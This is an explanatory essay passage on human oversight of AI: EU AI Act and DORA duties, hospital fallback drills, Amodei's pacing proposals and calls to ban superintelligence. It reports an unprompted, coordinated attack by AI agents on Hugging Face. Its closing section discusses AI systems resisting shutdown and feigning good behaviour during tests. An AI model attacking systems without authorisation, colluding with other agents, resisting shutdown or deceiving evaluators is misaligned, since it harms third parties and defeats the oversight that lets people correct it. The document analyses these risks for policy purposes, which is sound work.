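People could also forbid AI from making some decisions. In November 2026 Amodei denied a report that he wanted humanity to hand decisions over to AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy also applies to government by AI, even if AI would govern more efficiently. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying in February, of "life-critical, safety-critical cases", that "we really want to turn it over". The two statements are compatible if those cases are specific tasks.

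The line between a task and government is hard to draw, though. Deciding whether to audit one taxpayer looks like a task, but an AI that chooses every taxpayer to audit also decides, in effect, how strictly the state enforces tax law against shopkeepers and against banks. A limit on single decisions would not cover this.

The other weakness is that a person can keep a decision in name only. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, imagines a chief executive or military commander whose AI repeatedly gives good advice. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, he asks when that person's role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says Presidents Trump and Xi have agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. A person who approved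 each strike within two seconds would satisfy the agreement as he described it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warning that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions machines can take over from people.

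### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

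None of these duties applies yet. The law firm COBALT reports that an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk rules when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the original proposal would delay. The rules for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, AI could be doing most AI research before European law requires hiring systems to be stoppable.

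Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses several conditions for an effective override, including judgement, authority and a physical means of stopping the system. But it doesn't require anyone to be able to do the work once the system is off, so it does little to limit the disruption from stopping. A hospital with a well-trained overseer and a working stop button could still be unable to shut the system off safely, because no one there could take over its work.

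The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. If an outside technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan has to let the firm move to another supplier or bring the work in-house without disrupting its business or harming its customers. DORA also requires most firms to test their plans for operating through a computer failure at least once a year.

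The imaginary insurer shows the gap between the two laws. The AI Act's high-risk list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but probably not claims for car or home damage, in which case Article 14 would not apply to the insurer's claims AI. DORA would apply if the insurer bought the AI from an outside company, but moving the work "in-house" can mean running an open model on the insurer's own computers. The insurer could therefore meet every requirement by replacing one AI with another, even if none of its employees could settle a claim.

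### Whether such duties work

Article 14 does not yet apply and DORA has applied for less than two years, so neither has much of a record. American hospitals are an older example, since federal rules on health data have long required them to plan for computer failures. In a 2018 paper, Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 patient-safety reports and found 76 incidents that happened while electronic records were down. In 46% of these, staff had not followed the fallback procedures or the hospital had none. Only 28% of the reports indicated that staff had carried out the procedures successfully.

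The sample exaggerates how often plans fail, because people file such reports when something has gone wrong. A hospital that coped well during an outage wouldn't appear in it. Even so, the study shows that organisations legally required to have a plan often have staff who can't use it. A better test would compare similar organisations, with and without a duty to hold drills, after the same failure. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 might have allowed such a comparison, because it hit thousands of organisations on the same morning.

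### Amodei's plan to slow down

Fallbacks limit the harm from giving up a system that people already use. Other proposals would slow the arrival of superintelligence, or prevent it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and whatever coordination is possible with authoritarian governments. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because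 researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for the leading companies. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait itself. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if its safety work is not ready, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

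If companies must wait 90 days before using each new model to build its successor, the research feedback loop can repeat at most about four times a year, however capable the models become. A 14-day wait would allow 26 repeats, which would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion. The 90-day rule causes little delay while progress is slow. If a new model makes research twice as fast, a company that works with the old model for 90 days does what it could have done in 45 with the new one, so it loses 45 days. A company could get around the rule by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last, and using each one immediately.

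In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller experiments continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough and wants compulsory rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that they would be effective. He argues that companies could game their risk reports and that the evaluators already inside them lack the full access that employees have. A few hours after Amodei's second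 essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Such limits would require an agreed measure of superhuman intelligence, which does not exist.

### Proposals to pause or prohibit

Lifland and colleagues go further than Amodei. They think that if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is coming in 2027, the best response is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to give a SAR the intended goals, and that a SAR with the wrong goals would build its own successors.

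A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Its signers included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI needs a visible industry. ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print the best chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of those chips, and satellites can see the data centres. He warns that enforcement may be feasible for only a few years, because better algorithms and smaller chips will shrink the equipment a developer needs.

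Aguirre wants to ban AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. People could still build tools with one or two of these properties, such as a highly intelligent program that only designs proteins. To enforce the ban, he proposes strict legal liability and caps on computing power, including a limit of 10^27 operations for training a model. A fixed cap would become less effective as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at the rate Cunningham and colleagues report, a model that would take 700 times the capped amount of computing to train today could be trained within the cap in 2033, unless governments kept lowering it.

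In *Keep the Future Human*, he bases his case for a ban on four ways a race to AGI can end: the competitors stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to; one wins and stops the others; they destroy one another's ability to continue; or several reach superintelligence together. He thinks the second outcome leads to war, because a rival that expected to lose would have every reason to attack, and that in the fourth people lose control to the AI. He concludes that the competitors have to stop. His list omits the course Amodei prefers, in which the leaders use part of their lead to slow down while staying ahead. Whether that course is stable depends on how large the lead is and whether rivals can steal it.

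Miotti compares a ban to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Non-proliferation has been useful even though nine countries have nuclear weapons, because every additional country adds to the danger. But a ban on superintelligence would fail if a single developer built one, at least if Miotti is right that nobody could control it.

### Lost benefits and rivals

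Delay has a price. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost six million lives. There are about eight billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it cost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by

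6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

If a year of safety research would remove a tenth of that chance, someone who puts it at 3% gets a reduction of 0.3 percentage points and should accept the delay, while someone who puts it at 0.1% gets only 0.01 points and should refuse. The calculation leaves out future generations and the possibility that people survive but lose control, both of which favour delay. It also assumes that researchers use the time well and that nobody else builds a dangerous system meanwhile.

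Critics attack the last assumption most. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. They think that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself, so racing ahead would also help China. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is large enough to make Amodei's objection manageable, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. If he would, the dispute is about verification and diplomacy; otherwise, it is about how dangerous superintelligence is.

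The US government has rejected a slowdown. Trump said in September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI leadership as part of the contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible, while Congress is divided. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". China was no keener on the American companies' proposal, and dismissed Amodei's first essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto).

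The US government supports some supervision. Six companies that signed its voluntary accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim to have independent board members review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some members of Congress want far more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

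### If the system resists

Stop buttons, human vetoes and permissions that expire all work only if the AI complies. If it didn't, losing its legal permission wouldn't stop it.

Trained staff would still help, because an AI that people can do without has less to threaten them with. But the staff would need pumps with manual controls and information that the AI could not alter, such as printed medication lists or a copy of the records on a computer not connected to the system. A fallback designed for a power cut may include neither. A second supplier helps only if its AI would not cooperate with the first supplier's AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together and sacrificed themselves for the group, but they all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence of whether rival companies' models would do the same.

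Drills and outside evaluators are less reliable against a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it ends. A drill still measures what the staff can do without the AI, and the AI cannot fake that result if it is really off. Amodei's waiting period gives evaluators more time to catch a deception, but the company must keep the new model contained for up to 90 days.

A hospital's paper records would be of little use against a superintelligence that could overpower governments. A ban on building such an AI doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, because it doesn't exist yet, but every government and company able to build it would have to cooperate, including those that expect to win the race to do so.
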